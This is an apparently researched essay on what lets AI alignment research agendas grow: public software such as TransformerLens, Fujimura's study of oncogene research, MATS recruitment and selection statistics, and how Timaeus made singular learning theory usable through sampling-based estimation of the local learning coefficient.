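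None of these figures shows that the libraries caused their agendas to grow. Anthropic already had an interpretability team before TransformerLens existed, and AISI had government money. Large agendas also have more people to write and maintain shared software. Apollo's decision is the most direct evidence of a benefit. It shows that a public library saved an experienced team months of work, and a beginner would probably save more.

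### Fujimura's standardized package

Cancer research went through a similar change on a much larger scale. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, Joan Fujimura (1988) asked why so many biologists with different methods had turned to the same approach within a few years. She interviewed researchers and funders, observed work in university and company laboratories, and took part in courses on tumour biology.

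Her answer was a "standardized package", a theory combined with techniques that many laboratories could adopt. The theory was that cancer begins when certain normal genes turn into cancer-causing genes, called oncogenes. The techniques came from recombinant DNA technology, which lets biologists cut, copy and transfer pieces of DNA. A laboratory could use these techniques to manipulate a gene, and the theory to choose the gene and interpret the result.

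The techniques were difficult at first. Molecular biologists needed "golden hands" to separate pieces of DNA by size with a centrifuge, for example, and few people tried. Electrophoresis, which separates the pieces with an electric field, became routine once companies sold the equipment. By 1982 there was a printed manual of laboratory recipes, and researchers could order enzymes by post. One oncogene laboratory had so many requests for its DNA probes, which biologists use to find particular genes, that a technician was making and sending them full-time. The laboratory eventually gave its stocks to a nonprofit collection that supplied them to anyone for little more than the cost of shipping.

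Newcomers could then get results without mastering everything behind them. To test how easy his new method for reading DNA was, the biochemist Walter Gilbert gave it to a student who had never done such work. The student read about 1,000 units of DNA in seven months. By 1986, machines were doing tasks that had once been enough for a doctoral thesis.

Fujimura also emphasised "doable problems". Early oncogene researchers proposed questions that other laboratories could investigate with equipment they had or could easily get, and whose answers funders and journals would value. One researcher described the work as a series of obvious steps: identify a protein, copy its gene, then read the gene's sequence. Young scientists needed publications quickly, so they had good reason to choose such projects. A postdoc told Fujimura that these skills were certain to lead to a university or industry job,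 which Shlegeris could not have said about learning Haskell for MIRI.

The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, counted 54 oncogene projects in 1983 and 648 in 1987. The number doubled about every 13 months. Some of the increase may be due to labelling, since the agency first had a category for oncogenes in 1983. Funding for these projects also rose from $5.5 million to $103.2 million, so the package was not the only reason for the growth.

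Popularity also had drawbacks. Fujimura found that by 1984 many researchers were joining mainly because others had. One senior scientist complained that young researchers were adding small pieces to a "well-plowed field" and avoiding fundamental problems. Nanda later made a similar complaint about small refinements to sparse autoencoders. Fujimura studied one successful package and did not compare it with any that failed. She left open whether such packages matter as much in other fields.

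### What separates the two kinds of software

The table applies Fujimura's idea to MIRI's code and to TransformerLens.

| | MIRI's code, 2017–2020 | TransformerLens | Oncogene research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Private | Free to use and change | Published methods; materials by post |
| What a recruit already knows | For most AI researchers, not Haskell | Python and PyTorch | Ordinary laboratory work |
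| Documentation | None for outsiders | Tutorials with exercises and solutions | Manuals of recipes |
| First problems | Engineers had to choose much of their own work | A list of 200 open problems, many on small models | Copy or sequence a particular gene |

Public release matters because outsiders can't teach themselves with software they can't get. Garcon and TransformerLens share many features and serve the same kind of research. Anthropic could use Garcon to make its own staff more productive, but independent researchers couldn't benefit until Nanda wrote TransformerLens as a public version. Release alone is not enough, though. Kosoy and Appel published infra-Bayesianism openly from the start, and most readers still gave up on it.

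A widely used programming language matters because recruits have less to learn. Haskell software can spread widely among Haskell programmers, as Kmett's libraries did, but few AI researchers used Haskell. TransformerLens also had trouble when it moved away from the standard tools. In its first two versions, developers had to rewrite every new kind of model to fit the library's own design, and Larson writes that support for new models fell behind the field. Version 3.0 instead adds its features to the standard versions of models from Hugging Face, the main public collection.

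Users also need stable software. Early updates to TransformerLens sometimes broke existing code. Since version 2.0, the maintainers have allowed such breaking changes only in new major versions, and version 3.0 kept most old code working through a compatibility layer. This stability means a tutorial can stay useful for years, unlike many of the volunteer explanations of infra-Bayesianism.

Problems that a newcomer can finish may be the hardest part to supply. According to the TransformerLens documentation, interpretability has many easy problems left because too few people work on them. If MIRI had published its code with a good manual, newcomers might still have struggled to find a useful first project, because MIRI was trying to build a new foundation for AI and even its leaders weren't sure what would work.

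Theoretical agendas can do some of this without writing software. People can use a theorem without knowing how to prove it, just as they can use an enzyme ordered by post without knowing how to make it. Many physicists used Feynman diagrams in this way. An agenda would need to state its main results in familiar terms and offer problems that people can solve with them. It can also put the difficult mathematics inside a program, as Timaeus has done for singular learning theory with its devinterp package.

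## Where recruits come from and which agendas train them

Good software and clear explanations shorten training, but an agenda also needs recruits and someone to take them on. The MATS mentorship programme has the best records of both. MATS says it has trained more than 630 researchers, and it has twice interviewed organisations about the people they want to hire.

### Whom organisations want to hire

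In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed 31 senior researchers, funders, policy experts and organisation leaders. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues sort researchers into three types. Connectors, such as Paul Christiano, develop new research directions by linking theory to experiments. Iterators, such as Neel Nanda, run many experiments quickly and learn from the results. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

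| Employer or funder | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with under 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10–30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Few organisations wanted more Connectors. Most small organisations form around one founder's idea and need people to carry it out, and the large companies had a backlog of experiments to run. Yet many MATS applicants were aspiring Connectors with little experience.

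In the growth equation, Connectors also have a longer training lag than Iterators and use up more mentoring. A good engineer may need six months or more to become a useful Iterator. A Connector learns mostly by arguing with experienced researchers, who have little time.

These types don't correspond neatly to agendas. Most Connectors can run experiments, and a mathematician who works through Kosoy's list of open problems does something closer to an Iterator's job. The study barely covers pure theory, but in a footnote yams and colleagues write that they believe there are few opportunities for theorists whose work is not tied to current AI systems. Someone who learns a rare toolkit may therefore have nowhere to use it, which would lower an agenda's conversion rate even if the toolkit were easy to learn.

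One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The interviews measured demand from existing employers, and a theoretical agenda with three people has hardly any jobs to offer. Low demand for theorists therefore results partly from their agendas being small, so it can't fully explain why those agendas are small.

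John Teichman did 23 more interviews for MATS in late 2025, and this time the main shortage was of senior people who could supervise others. Even organisations with money were turning away promising juniors, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well. They hired people who needed little supervision and relied on recommendations from trusted colleagues. Adam Gleave had described the same limit on mentoring five years earlier. Teichman's report summarises impressions and gives no counts, but the shortage is probably worse for agendas with rare toolkits, which can seldom hire a supervisor from outside.

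Most of the technical organisations in the second round expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. That would help theorists, but the forecast may be unreliable. In 2024, interviewees made conflicting predictions about future needs, and MATS has not formally checked how accurate its first study proved to be.

### Wentworth's case for recruiting physicists

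Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, argues that the field has been recruiting the wrong people. Most newcomers find nowhere to start on the hardest problems in alignment, so they turn to easier ones. In his experience, physicists who understand the hardest problems tend to see ways to attack them. He puts the required knowledge at roughly the level of a physics postdoc. He cares about the knowledge, not the qualification, and has only an undergraduate degree. But he thinks a doctorate in most other technical fields, including machine learning, provides less of that knowledge.

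According to Wentworth, the field had recruited mainly from university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The clubs' members were mostly ordinary science and engineering students. He had tried to train such people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He would instead recruit physicists and give them a community mostly separate from the existing field.

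If he is right, working on the hard problems takes years of preparation, but thousands of people have already had that preparation at university. The solution would be to recruit them more effectively, and the agendas would not need to simplify their mathematics.

A later reviewer of the post said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars. Of the 63 scholars described in MATS's retrospective on its winter 2023–24 programme (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024), about 28% had a doctorate or were studying for one, and another 30% had a master's degree or were working towards one. Most were therefore not ordinary undergraduates, but only 10% had finished a doctorate. Wentworth would probably not count many of those as technically qualified, so the figures don't refute his claim. A second reviewer agreed with him that the student clubs were a problem.

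Mentors in theoretical subjects disagree about how much a recruit needs to know. Recruits apply directly to a stream, which is a mentor or group of mentors with a shared agenda. A London stream on heuristic arguments asked for the mathematics, physics or computer science knowledge of "a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university". Another stream, on how intelligent agents model and threaten each other, has no required qualifications.

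Abram Demski, who runs a MATS stream on agent foundations, says a person's fit is roughly proportional to their philosophical skill times their mathematical skill. Someone excellent at one with almost none of the other could still be an acceptable fit, but would be at a disadvantage. For example, a brilliant mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to tell which theorems are useful. The number of people in mathematics and physics departments therefore overstates the pool of strong recruits for agent foundations, even if all of them would consider joining.

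### Whether theorists are scarce or seldom asked

MATS has advertised to theorists, though not always in ways that would help theoretical agendas. In November 2025, MATS (2025) used DMANET, a mailing list for researchers in discrete mathematics and algorithms, to invite applications to Nanda's interpretability stream. *Apply by Jun. 7* (MATS, 2026) advertised the whole autumn programme, but it went to the same list on 3 June, four days before the deadline.

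The best evidence about supply comes from the summer 2026 applications. At the first stage, applicants ticked the research tracks that interested them, and mentors later ranked the candidates they would accept. The table's counts come from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, except the last row, which is the difference between the two rows above it.

| Stage | Ticked Empirical | Ticked Theory | All applicants |
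|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,683 | 687 | 2,203 |
| Reached mentors' review | 638 | 229 | 804 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 147 | 75 | 189 |
| Received an offer | 107 | 36 | 126 |
| Went on the waiting list | 40 | 39 | 63 |

People who ticked Theory were 31% of applicants but 62% of the waiting list. Among ranked applicants, 48% of those who ticked Theory received an offer, compared with 73% of those who ticked Empirical. Mentors apparently found more theorists they would accept than they had room for. If there were too few capable theorists, we would expect a short waiting list and perhaps some empty places.

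However, applicants could tick as many tracks as they liked, and ticking Theory didn't commit them to anything. Only 19 offers went to people who hadn't ticked Empirical, so at least 17 of the 36 successful Theory applicants had ticked both. Some of them probably joined empirical streams, and some of the 39 on the waiting list may have been waiting for an empirical place. The analysis is also unsigned and appears outside MATS's own website.

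Conferences provide weaker evidence. Wentworth said that the people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, saw ways to tackle the hard problems and were often making progress. A second conference, ODYSSEY, followed in 2025. Conferences like these suggest that more theorists are interested in alignment than the headcounts of theoretical agendas imply. But attending a conference for a week is much easier than leaving a job, and because attendees are already interested, their attendance is little evidence about mathematicians who have never thought about alignment.

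Britain's £30 million Alignment Project could reach some of those people, because a research grant can pay academics to work on alignment without leaving their universities. If many established theorists apply, that would suggest they had lacked a practical offer. It would not show that an invitation alone would have been enough, since the offer comes with a lot of money. An agenda would gain few new mentors if grant holders returned to their old subjects when the money ran out.

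There are therefore probably more people who want to do some kind of theoretical alignment work than there are places for them. This may not be true of every agenda. Kosoy's mentorship programme, for example, attracted only modest interest. Plenty of mathematicians might be willing to work on alignment but not to spend a year learning infra-Bayesianism.

### MATS cohort by cohort

MATS has grown quickly, but the number of people who want to join has grown faster. The first two mentor counts below come from announcements made when the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative ran the programme, so the final numbers may differ.

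| Cohort | Scholars | Mentors | Scholar acceptance | Mentor acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | – | 6 | 33% | 100% |
| Winter 2022–23 | – | 17 | – | – |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 23 | 15% | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | – | 44% |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 4.3% | about 50% |
| Winter 2026 | – | – | – | 27% |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 5.7% | – |

Rocket and colleagues give totals of both 20 and 23 mentors for winter 2023–24, but they list 23 by name. The summer 2025 totals are less reliable than the others because they come from Longterm Wiki, an aggregator. The 4.3% rate for that cohort is based on everyone who began an application, and the rate was about 7% among people who completed every stage.

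In *AI safety undervalues founders*, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd (2025) reports that applications from would-be scholars were growing 1.8-fold a year and those from would-be mentors 2.2-fold, while the number of working researchers grew only 1.25-fold. At these rates, scholar applications double about every 14 months and mentor applications in under 11 months, while the research workforce takes just over three years to double.

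Supervisors can be scarce even though many people offer to mentor for MATS. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and wanted 223 scholars in total, but MATS planned to take 80. Supervising someone for a few weeks, while MATS handles the housing and administration, is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee for years. MATS also turned down mentors whom its advisers rated poorly. In the winter 2023–24 survey, 95% of mentors said that taking one more scholar would have slowed their own projects.

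### Which agendas got the places

In summer 2023, according to MATS, a third of scholars' final projects were evaluations or demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and a fifth were mechanistic interpretability. The next winter, interpretability accounted for 52% of scholars' talks, and mechanistic interpretability alone for 37%. Rocket and colleagues thought this was too much. They worried that a programme with about 60 scholars could accidentally steer a field of about 500 technical researchers. They planned to move places from mechanistic interpretability to evaluations, control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy AI could do) and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check).

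A year later, MATS's records show the change. The acceptance rates are calculated from its counts.

| Track, winter 2024–25 | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Rate | Scholars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |

Interpretability had the most would-be mentors and the lowest acceptance rate, and its share of scholars had fallen to 23%. Evidently, an agenda with an ordinary toolkit can produce more willing mentors than a training programme accepts.

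The agency track covers agent foundations along with research on cooperation between AI systems, on learning human values, and on "shard theory", an account of how training gives rise to values. Advisers rated its mentors about as highly as the average applicant, although only one of the 12 advisers worked on agent foundations. MATS accepted some mentors with middling ratings to keep a range of research directions. But agency mentors averaged 1.7 scholars each, compared with 2.6 in interpretability. Mentors' preferences helped determine these numbers, so MATS may not have been limiting the agency track's growth.

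The agency track also received 13% of the places, although by McAleese's count agent foundations, including Kosoy's group, has little more than 1% of the field's technical staff. The track is much broader than agent foundations, so the comparison is loose, but MATS does not seem to have given theoretical work less than its share of places. If such agendas remain small, many of their trainees must be leaving, or too few become mentors.

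### The claim about six agency mentors

Some critics say that MATS has moved away from the basic questions of alignment. One claim is that an early cohort had six mentors working on the principles of agency: John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy, Nate Soares, Vivek Hebbar, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman. The SERI MATS announcement for winter 2022–23 lists 17 mentors, including all six (35%). However, it doesn't give their agendas, and Armstrong and Gorman, who worked mainly on how AI systems could learn human values, count as agency researchers only if "agency" is defined fairly broadly.

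That cohort may have been a high point. The previous summer, only two of the six mentors SERI announced, Wentworth and Armstrong, were on the critics' list. By winter 2023–24, only Kosoy remained, in a group of 23. Hebbar, a mentor in 2022, later co-wrote a paper on training language models to resist harmful behaviour, which is ordinary machine-learning work.

The six agency mentors in winter 2024–25 made up 16% of all mentors, though the agency category also included research on cooperation. The Theory track at MATS for autumn 2026 has eight streams. Two, including Demski's, are about agency in general. The others cover ARC's research, AI welfare, conceptual reasoning, proofs that an AI's output is correct, and two theories of how neural networks learn and represent the world.

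The critics are right that agent foundations once had a much larger share of the mentors. But MATS did not cause all of that decline, because MIRI ended its research in 2024 and fewer such mentors were available. Other theoretical work has since taken some of the places. MATS gives theory its own track, although the programme dropped the word from its name when it changed from "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars" to "Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security".

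### How selection can favour standard skills

A selection process can favour one toolkit without anyone intending it. In summer 2026, MATS gave each applicant to its Empirical track a score:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills.

Machine-learning engineering made up 50% of the technical score, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. The technical score was 35% of the total, so mathematics counted for 7% of the total and the two kinds of engineering for 28%.

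MATS also adjusted the research score for the relevance of the applicant's past work. It left the score unchanged for directly relevant work, but multiplied it by 0.85 for work in a neighbouring area and by 0.60 for distant work. If two applicants both earn 80 out of 100 for research skills, the one with directly relevant experience gets 40 points towards the total, while a mathematician from a distant field gets 24. This 16-point gap is more than twice what the mathematician could gain from a perfect mathematics score.

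A score like this is reasonable for choosing people to run experiments, but it may rely too much on engineering. *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, MATS's review of the same applications, found that machine-learning engineering had more weight than its ability to predict mentors' rankings justified. When interpretability streams ranked candidates themselves, they put a lot of weight on mathematics (MATS, 2026, *MATS fellow selection*). Some candidates those mentors would have liked may never have reached them.

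Coding tests raise a similar problem. In winter 2023–24, 40% of accepted scholars had a perfect score on CodeSignal, a commercial test of general programming, compared with 15% of applicants. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that in three later cohorts, a randomly chosen accepted applicant outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 70–78% of the time. But scholars' scores had almost no relation to how highly mentors rated their work, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02.

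MATS takes this as strong evidence against using the test, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because mentors rated only the scholars who got in, most of whom were presumably good programmers. The test could still be useful for keeping out poor programmers even if it doesn't distinguish among good ones. Scores also correlated negatively with mentors' ratings of "mission alignment" (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14), so in each cohort the better programmers tended to seem slightly less committed to the programme's aims.

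For winter 2027, MATS requires tests of coding and research judgement only for the Empirical track, while Theory applicants go straight to choosing streams. The tests therefore mainly affect who joins the empirical agendas. They are more likely to keep out a mathematician who might have become a good interpretability researcher than one who wants to work with Demski.

Measures of success can also discourage theoretical work. MATS advertises its alumni's publications, citations and jobs. Among the papers it lists for winter 2023–24, one showing that language models recognise and prefer their own writing has 449 citations, while one by Ali Cataltepe and Kosoy, on a mathematical language for describing simple machines, has three. Some of the experimental papers also have hardly any citations, so the overall gap is smaller than the one between these two papers. But a scholar who needs a visible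 result within ten or twelve weeks has good reason to choose an experiment, and MATS says that theoretical work usually takes longer.

### Kidd's defence and his critics

Kidd does not deny that MATS favours experiments. In a 2023 reply, MATS said that projects which frequently "touch reality" often have the highest expected value. It supported more speculative agendas mainly for their "exploration value", the chance that one might change how the field thinks. It also acknowledged that funders' preferences partly influenced its choice of mentors.

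In 2025, Kidd described MATS's aim as a "broad church". MATS picks some mentors for diversity and chooses advisers who disagree with each other. He also argued that the field had moved from theory to experiments, so a programme that follows its mentors would move too. He said most of the technical mentors admired by critics wanted people who could do research well and expected them to learn strategy on the job.

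Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit supporting the field, replied that training programmes face pressure to supply whatever large employers want. He claimed that half the people finishing MATS couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd called this incorrect. A scholar who had attended both the summer 2023 and summer 2025 cohorts thought it was "sadly somewhat true" of a few people but not of most. The scholar also thought the later cohort had fewer outstanding people and fewer incompetent ones, which is roughly what one would expect from more careful testing.

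Kidd also said that mentor ratings and other measures of technical ability had consistently increased. The later analysis doesn't support this for ratings, which averaged between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from summer 2024 to winter 2026. Even rising ratings would not have addressed Habryka's point, because mentors who want good programmers will rate them highly.

Another critic accused MATS of removing nearly all its mentors who worked on the real problems. Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two people, that an expert committee and feedback from past scholars had informed the decision, and that one of the two had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a trainee. The critic admitted making the accusation without an argument and praised how well MATS is run, but did not accept deferring to a committee as an excuse, because if most of the field has the wrong priorities, a committee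 drawn from it will share them.

This is a disagreement about which research is worth doing, and admissions data can't settle it. But the data show that MATS can change an agenda's intake substantially within a year, as it did with interpretability. So the number of researchers an agenda trains depends partly on what a few people at MATS and its funders think of it, regardless of how difficult its toolkit is.

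### Programmes built for theory

Theorists also have their own programmes. PIBBSS, since renamed Principles of Intelligence, brings researchers from fields that study intelligent behaviour into alignment. It had supported both mentors MATS dropped, and has run a residency with ILIAD to develop new agendas. Dovetail, Altair's group, runs a fellowship for people who are strong in mathematics. These programmes can judge applicants by the skills their agendas need, but they can't be large without more mentors. Dovetail has about five full-time staff. Kosoy planned for two to four trainees, while MATS had 120 in a single summer.

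Giving recruits more time might help as much as adding places. MATS scholars can apply for a 6–12 month extension, and MATS has recently accepted about 80% of those who apply. Its new Residency supports researchers for 6–24 months. Someone learning a rare toolkit could spend most of a ten-week programme on background reading, but two years might be enough to produce original work and begin helping others.

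### Alumni who return as mentors

An agenda can keep growing from within only if some of its trainees return as mentors. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in the field, but it doesn't report how many mentor in the agenda that trained them. A scholar who studies agent foundations and then takes a job in evaluations counts toward the 75%, even though agent foundations has lost a potential mentor. The 75% is therefore an upper limit on the average share of trainees who return to mentor in their original agenda. The true share must be much lower, since most alumni have not become mentors at all.

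Nanda's stream shows how many people one mentor can train when the toolkit is common. He has worked with about 60 MATS scholars since winter 2022–23, or roughly 17 a year, while the illustrative cases for the growth equation assumed two a year. Even if only one in ten of his scholars became a mentor in interpretability, he would produce more than one new mentor a year. A short trial lets him consider many people before committing much time to them. In winter 2023–24, he took 30 into a month of online training and kept ten. Kosoy could run a similar trial only if she could find 30 people with enough mathematics to start it.

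The alumni who do return as mentors don't always teach what they learned. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, is both an alumnus and a mentor at MATS, and alumni also helped found Simplex, whose work on computational mechanics is the basis of a stream in the Theory track. Jesse Hoogland is the clearest case of someone changing agendas. According to an archived MATS page, he trained in Evan Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI, where he became interested in how AI systems develop during training. He returned as a mentor in winter 2023–24 alongside Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, and now leads Timaeus. His move gave singular learning theory a mentor who had already had some training in another agenda, and left Hubinger's agenda with one fewer possible mentor.

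## Singular learning theory: rare mathematics made usable by engineers

Singular learning theory (SLT), the agenda that Hoogland moved to, is the hardest case for the claim. SLT depends on algebraic geometry, which hardly anyone in machine learning has studied, so its toolkit should have kept the agenda small. Yet Timaeus grew from four people in October 2023 to about 20 in spring 2026, and it did not ask for deep knowledge of the theory in any of its research job advertisements during that time.

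### What the local learning coefficient measures

A network's loss is a number that measures its errors. For a tolerance ε, V(ε) is the volume of parameter settings near the trained network whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε<sup>λ</sup>, and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, and its loss is x² + y². The settings with a loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε, with area πε. The area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1.

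Now suppose the loss is x², which doesn't depend on y. If both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the settings with a loss below ε form a strip 2√ε wide and 2 high. Its area is 4√ε, so λ = 1/2. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc's area a hundredfold but the strip's only tenfold.

The second model is simpler in that its parameters need less precision. Halving an already small error takes about λ extra bits, which is one bit for the disc and half a bit for the strip.

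In both examples, λ is half the number of parameters that matter, which we can count without algebraic geometry. Neural networks are harder because their flat regions can cross. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of x²y⁴, which is zero along both axes. Here λ is 1/4, less than for the strip, although each parameter matters somewhere.

Sumio Watanabe found the general formula for V(ε), which sometimes has an extra logarithmic factor. His proof uses Heisuke Hironaka's theorem that a change of variables can turn a complicated singular shape into simple pieces. On each piece the loss looks like a product of powers, such as x²y⁴, and a mathematician can read off the exponent. Finding the right change of variables for a given kind of network is very difficult, and mathematicians have exact values of the exponent for only a few kinds.

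### Estimating it by sampling

Lau and colleagues avoided this step by estimating λ from random samples. Starting from the trained parameters, a program wanders among nearby settings, favouring those with a low loss, and records the loss at each one. The estimate is

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained network),

where n is the number of training examples and β = 1/log n. The program visits each setting with a probability proportional to e<sup>−nβL</sup>, where L is its loss.

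The two small models show why this works. Let nβ = 100. For the loss x² + y², x and y each follow a bell curve with a variance of 1/200, so x² and y² each average 0.005. The average loss is therefore 0.01, and multiplying by 100 gives λ = 1. For the loss x², the average is 0.005, so λ = 1/2. The program gets both answers without measuring an area or working out which parameters matter. In general, if V(ε) is proportional to ε<sup>λ</sup>, the average excess loss is λ/(nβ).

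Each sampling step is an ordinary training step plus random noise and a pull back towards the trained network that stops the program from drifting away along a flat direction. It takes about as much compute as a training step, and an engineer who can train a network already knows how to write most of the code.

Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, one of the few kinds for which mathematicians know the exact value of λ. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. They also tested the method on an image classifier, whose true λ is unknown. Training settings that improved the classifier's accuracy on new images also lowered its estimated λ, even though the training loss had reached zero in most runs and could no longer be used to distinguish the settings. For networks like this, a researcher can compare estimates between similar models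 but can't trust the absolute numbers.

Timaeus turned the method into a free Python package. In version 2.0 of *DevInterp* (Snell, Wind and colleagues, 2026), a user passes a model, a dataset and a few settings to one function, which returns an estimate of λ. The introductory example runs on a public language model with half a billion parameters. Other parts of the package work with TransformerLens and more than 85 types of model from Hugging Face, so interpretability researchers can use familiar tools.

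Choosing the settings is the hard part, because the estimate can be badly wrong if the steps are too large or the pull is too strong. Timaeus warned users of version 1 that estimation was "more of an art than a science" and would take "some time and pain". Version 2.0 comes with a guide to choosing the settings, but the results are still sensitive to them. Choosing them well is a skill from computational statistics, and someone can learn it without knowing Hironaka's theorem.

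The package had not spread very widely by late 2024, when it had 75 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and eight contributors, according to Snyk's *devinterp* page. But people outside Timaeus have adopted the method. *Almost Bayesian* (2025), a study of how training moves through parameter space, uses both the definition and the estimator from Lau and colleagues.

### What still needs the full theory

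A user of the package can see that λ has changed but may not know why. Hoogland told Daniel Filan about one application in *38.2*, a late 2024 interview for the AXRP podcast. His team froze most of a small language model and estimated λ for one attention head (a component that moves information between words) at a time. Heads with different jobs had different λ curves during training. When the team measured λ on computer code, two induction heads that had looked alike had different curves, and one turned out to specialise in syntax and punctuation.

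The team used the theory to decide which quantity to measure, but to work out what the heads were doing, they also disabled parts of the model and read examples, as other interpretability researchers do. Hoogland said other techniques could probably have sorted the heads too.

Specialists are still needed to invent new quantities, prove when the estimates converge and extend the theory to new kinds of training. Timaeus said one of its projects, on how a model behaves when its inputs change, required "nontrivial theoretical progress in SLT". A January 2026 paper extends the theory to reinforcement learning. Exact values also matter, because nobody could have checked the estimator without them.

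### Timaeus from 2023 to 2026

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, developed the first programme for applying SLT to alignment. In June 2023, the agenda's supporters held a two-week meeting in Berkeley. *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023) invited the public to watch the first week of tutorials online. Hoogland, Murfet and two others launched Timaeus that October with a $142,000 grant.

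| Date | Staff | Funding or needs |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 4, plus 2 research assistants about to start | $142,000 grant |
| February 2024 | 6 | Short of senior researchers; pay well below the field's usual rates |
| Early 2025 | 8, soon up to 12 | About $2.5 million for the year |
| Spring 2026 | About 20 | Funders include Coefficient Giving and the UK AI Security Institute |

Growing from four people to 20 in two and a half years means doubling about every 13 months, or about every 15 months counting from the six people in February 2024. At the field's recent growth rate of 32% a year, a group of four would have reached only eight. McAleese's figure of eight for September 2025 was probably out of date, since Timaeus already had eight people at the start of the year. Some of its researchers have since joined Resolution, a larger organisation founded with people from the AI Security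 Institute.

The agenda grew more slowly than Timaeus did. Timaeus also named 13 collaborators at its launch and later hired some of them. Murfet was a university mathematician until early 2025, when he left to direct research at Timaeus full-time. Such moves add to Timaeus's headcount without bringing anyone new to SLT, though they let people spend more time on it.

Timaeus's 2025 budget was also about 17 times its initial grant, and without that money it could not have paid for this growth. In this case, rare mathematics did not prevent fast growth once there was money, but it may still have had some effect.

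The number of papers also rose. Timaeus' *Latest News* lists one from 2023, two from 2024 and 12 from 2025. It leaves out at least one early paper, so the true increase was a little smaller.

### What the job advertisements asked for

Timaeus's founders began recruiting before the launch. *Open Call for Research Assistants in Developmental Interpretability* (2023) said the team was leaning towards skilled experimenters with no knowledge of SLT over weaker programmers who knew some. It offered $17.50 an hour, which one reader calculated was at least 76% less than a machine-learning engineer would earn at Google. Even so, 70 people applied. Many of the applications were poor, and the team invited ten people to interview.

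| Advertisement | Research posts | Main requirements | Pay in US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 1–4 assistants | Software and machine-learning skills | 17.50 an hour |
| July 2024 | 2 assistants | Strong Python and machine-learning engineering | From 35 an hour |
| Early 2025 | 1 lead, 2 scientists, 1 engineer | Doctorate or equivalent for the lead; bachelor's degree for the others | 70,000–140,000 a year |
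| August 2025 | 1 engineer | Bachelor's degree and software skills | 70,000–140,000 a year |
| January 2026 | Scientists and engineers | Graduate degree or equivalent for scientists; bachelor's or equivalent for engineers | 50–100 an hour |
| Spring 2026 | 3 scientists, 1 engineer | As in January, with separate profiles for scientists | 80,000–200,000 a year |

In July 2024, Timaeus wanted assistants to have completed the equivalent of ARENA, a machine-learning engineering course for people who want to work on AI safety, and considered knowledge of SLT only a bonus. From early 2025 onwards, it asked for some familiarity with its research but not in-depth knowledge of the theory, even from the person who would lead projects and train others. It used the same wording for its engineer role that August.

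By January 2026, Timaeus required its scientists to have a graduate degree or equivalent, though a bachelor's degree had been enough a year earlier. *Research Scientist and Research Engineer Roles Timaeus* doesn't give a reason. Timaeus may have had more good applicants, or the research may have become harder to join. These posts also depended on grants lasting six to twelve months, which could have deterred people who wanted a secure job.

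The spring advertisement is the clearest evidence of specialisation. Timaeus described three kinds of scientist: an experimenter who can run large models, a theorist who can prove theorems, and a statistician who can improve the sampling. The theorist would ideally have a doctorate but could come from several branches of mathematics, physics or computer science. Someone who fits one of these descriptions is much easier to find than someone who fits all three.

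Timaeus's streams at MATS worked in a similar way. An earlier stream, described in MATS's *Developmental Interpretability*, gave priority to people with software experience. Applicants spent ten hours on a small research problem, and those also applying to Neel Nanda's stream could submit the same work if it was relevant. Timaeus was therefore recruiting partly from the same pool as mechanistic interpretability. In a later stream, described in MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*, applicants didn't need to know SLT when they applied, but those who passed the first round had to do some background reading on it.

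### Where the contributors came from

The launch announcement names 19 people, including research assistants and outside collaborators. The table counts each person once, by the main affiliation or background the announcement gives.

| Background | People |
|---|---|
| University of Melbourne | 7 |
| AI safety research, with no other field given | 4 |
| Physics | 3 |
| Mathematics outside Melbourne | 2 |
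| Neuroscience | 1 |
| Not given | 2 |

The Melbourne group consisted of Murfet, the statistician Susan Wei and five doctoral students. Only Hoogland, one of the three physicists, was identified as a MATS alumnus, and nobody was described as trained in machine learning. The agenda therefore began with a university group whose members already knew the theory or were learning it at the university's expense, while Kosoy had no comparable department to draw on.

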